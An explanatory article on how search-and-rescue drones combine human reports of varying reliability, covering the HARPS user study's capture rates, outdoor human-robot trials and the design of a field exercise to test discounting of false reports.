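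The drone's belief about the hiker's position needs a similar check. Naveen and colleagues measure *information gain* at the target's true location, which is positive if the robot gives that location more probability than an even spread would. For the hiker, an assessor can calculate it as log₂(p/0.25), where p is the probability the drone gives his true sector. After the walker says "D", the full system scores +0.9 if the hiker is in D and −0.1 if he is in A. With full trust in the walker, the drone scores −0.7 if the hiker is in A. If it has set the probability of A to zero, it scores minus infinity.

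### Signs of failure in a mission log

After a real search, the log may be the only evidence of how the drone used its advice. Four signs deserve attention:

| Sign | What the log might show | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief collapses onto a wrong area | One report raises D from 0.10 to above 0.99, or another sector falls to zero | The drone assumes almost no reports are false, or treats a guess as a limit |
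| Repeated searches of one place | A third search of D in a row, with no new report | The drone counted a rumour several times, or its route planner is failing |
| No recovery after an empty search | D stays near 0.47 instead of falling to about 0.15 | The search result never reached the belief |
| A person's reports no longer change anything | The belief is the same before and after several new reports from her | Her reliability score is too low, or the software can't interpret her words |

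None of these signs proves that the advice was at fault. In the HARPS study with human participants, three of the four runs with the most sketches failed, and the drone repeated its routes. Burks and colleagues blame the planner, which had too many possible questions to compare. A person's reports should also stop having an effect if she only repeats herself.

The assessor can often find out why the drone keeps returning to D by replaying the log with one report removed. If the drone still returns, that report wasn't the reason. This works only if the log records the person's original words, the software's interpretation, the time, the belief before and after the report, and the drone's next action. Jiang and colleagues couldn't compare how their robot recovered from different kinds of failure outdoors, because their logs didn't reliably distinguish one kind from another.

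### Thirty-six people and a moving target

The HARPS study shows how real people use such a system. Burks and colleagues recruited 36 students and local residents in Boulder, Colorado. Three worked in search and rescue and two were professional drone operators, but most had no experience with drones. Each had up to 15 minutes to help a simulated drone catch a target, which meant coming within 75 metres of it. The target could drive along roads or cross open ground on foot.

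Participants watched the landscape through seven fixed cameras and could also see the drone's video. They sketched landmarks on a map for use in statements such as "The target is inside the mountains". Each person tried three ways of communicating, in random order. In one, they only answered the drone's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In another, they only volunteered remarks, and in the third, they did both. The researchers also ran the drone 40 times without a person.

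| | No human | Answers only | Remarks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures | 19 of 40 | 28 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Capture rate | 47.5% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| Average time, successful runs only | 338 s | 303 s | 313 s | 305 s |
| Average time, counting failures as 900 s | 633 s | 436 s | 378 s | 322 s |

(The paper's table gives 45.5 per cent for the lone drone, but no number of captures in 40 runs produces that figure. The last row is a calculation from the other results and assumes that the lone drone also had 15 minutes.)

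The capture rate doubled when people could both answer and volunteer. Across all three conditions it was 88 per cent, nearly double. People clearly helped, but the ranking of the three conditions is less certain, because the gap between 32 and 35 captures could easily be luck. The average times of successful runs don't show most of the benefit, because they exclude the lone drone's 21 failures.

People whose statements were more accurate tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in capture times. Participants answered 57 per cent of the drone's questions on average, and those who answered more did no better. One caught the target in 188 seconds after answering 31 per cent of the questions, and another in 168 seconds after answering 80 per cent. In the simulations, however, the drone made more captures when the human was available to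 answer more often. Some participants said they hadn't noticed that the drone was asking them something.

Several participants did things that the model of accuracy and availability doesn't cover. One deliberately gave a false report to steer the drone away from a town it kept returning to. This worked, and a later, accurate report led to the capture. Another put the target in the wrong place on the map, but close enough to bring the drone into the right area, where its questions narrowed down the position. People who tried to direct the drone to particular places often did badly. Others were frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore them, although it was sometimes flying to cut off the target's escape.

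Workload was moderate, at 3.2 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 7. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether workload was higher when people only answered questions or when they could also volunteer remarks. People trusted the drone slightly more when they could do both than when they could only volunteer remarks, but this difference could be due to chance.

The study compared a robot that received advice with one that didn't. It didn't test a robot that trusted advice fully or one that discounted all advice by a fixed amount, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from allowing for human error.

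### Trials with real robots

Several groups have since tested people and robots outdoors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran six pairs of half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, with 16 objects hidden on each course. With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of the 96 objects. Without direction, they found 81. (The mission tables add up to 79, and the total of 81 seems to include two objects scored after time had run out.)

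Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the undirected robots struggled to get through a narrow gap and found 7 objects instead of 14. Only two operators took part, both experts, and directing the robots was more work for them than watching. The directed mission always came first, so an operator already knew the course when he checked the robots' finds on the undirected mission. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 outdoor study by randomizing the order of the conditions.

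In 2026, Naveen and colleagues also tried their language method on a Spot robot. They saw the same trends as in simulation, but ran only three trials. The indoor target-search trials had one participant. None of these experiments both planted false reports and compared ways of discounting them.

### What simulated advisers leave out

A simulated adviser, such as the astronaut in the Mars survey, makes only the mistakes programmed into it. Zhang and colleagues gave their drones one fixed clue text, so their test can't show how the system would cope if the caller left out the stream or described it differently. Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators answered every alert at once, but the HARPS participants missed nearly half of the questions.

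People also react to the robot. They may lie to correct its route, stop talking when it seems to ignore them, or change their minds after seeing its map. A program could imitate these reactions, but only after someone had observed how often they occur and what causes them.

### A field exercise

A rescue team could collect that evidence in a valley divided into four sectors. A volunteer plays the hiker on 20 missions and hides in sector A on eight, B on six, C on four and D on two, which matches the drone's prior. Two other people in similar jackets walk nearby. Twelve volunteers follow set routes and radio in any sighting in their own words. The organisers don't tell them to make mistakes, because they want to find out which mistakes the volunteers make. On a few missions, however, an organiser starts a false rumour, or the hiker moves to another sector after someone has seen him.

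The walkers finish reporting before any drone flies. The team then tests the four versions in random order, playing the recorded reports to each while the hiker stays in place. Neither the pilot nor the person who confirms a find should know which version is flying or where the hiker is. Eighty 15-minute flights would take 20 hours of flying time.

*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise without human advice. The researchers kept 78 volunteers spread over three zones of a Croatian mountain by sending them on a treasure hunt, and compared the number of people their drone should have detected with the number it did detect. Some volunteers forgot to fill in their logs, and others lost their internet connection and strayed out of their zones. In a test with advice, the walkers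 should therefore carry trackers that record their positions automatically, and cameras that show whom they saw.

The drone's detection rate also needs checking on the day. Based on an earlier trial, Dumenčić and colleagues expected their software to detect 95 per cent of the people in pictures at one level of detail, but it detected 68 per cent on one mission and 37 per cent on another. If the hiker's drone assumed a rate of 80 per cent when the true rate was 37 per cent, an empty search of D would raise the probability that the walker was wrong from 0.32 to 0.48 instead of 0.38, because the drone would underestimate its chance of missing someone who was there.

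Recorded reports can't show how people respond to the drone, so the exercise needs a second part. Several coordinators each work live with the full-trust version and the full system, in random order. They see the drone's map and answer its questions while doing their usual radio work. After each mission, the assessor asks whether they tried to steer the drone by telling it anything they didn't believe.

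Twenty missions can reveal only large differences. If two versions had different outcomes on six missions, one of them would have to succeed on all six before luck became an unlikely explanation. The assessor can also feed the recorded mistakes into thousands of simulated searches in place of invented errors. The team should set its pass marks before the first flight. For example, it could require the full system to find the hiker at least as often as the lone robot on the missions with a rumour, and never to search the same sector three times in a row without a new report.
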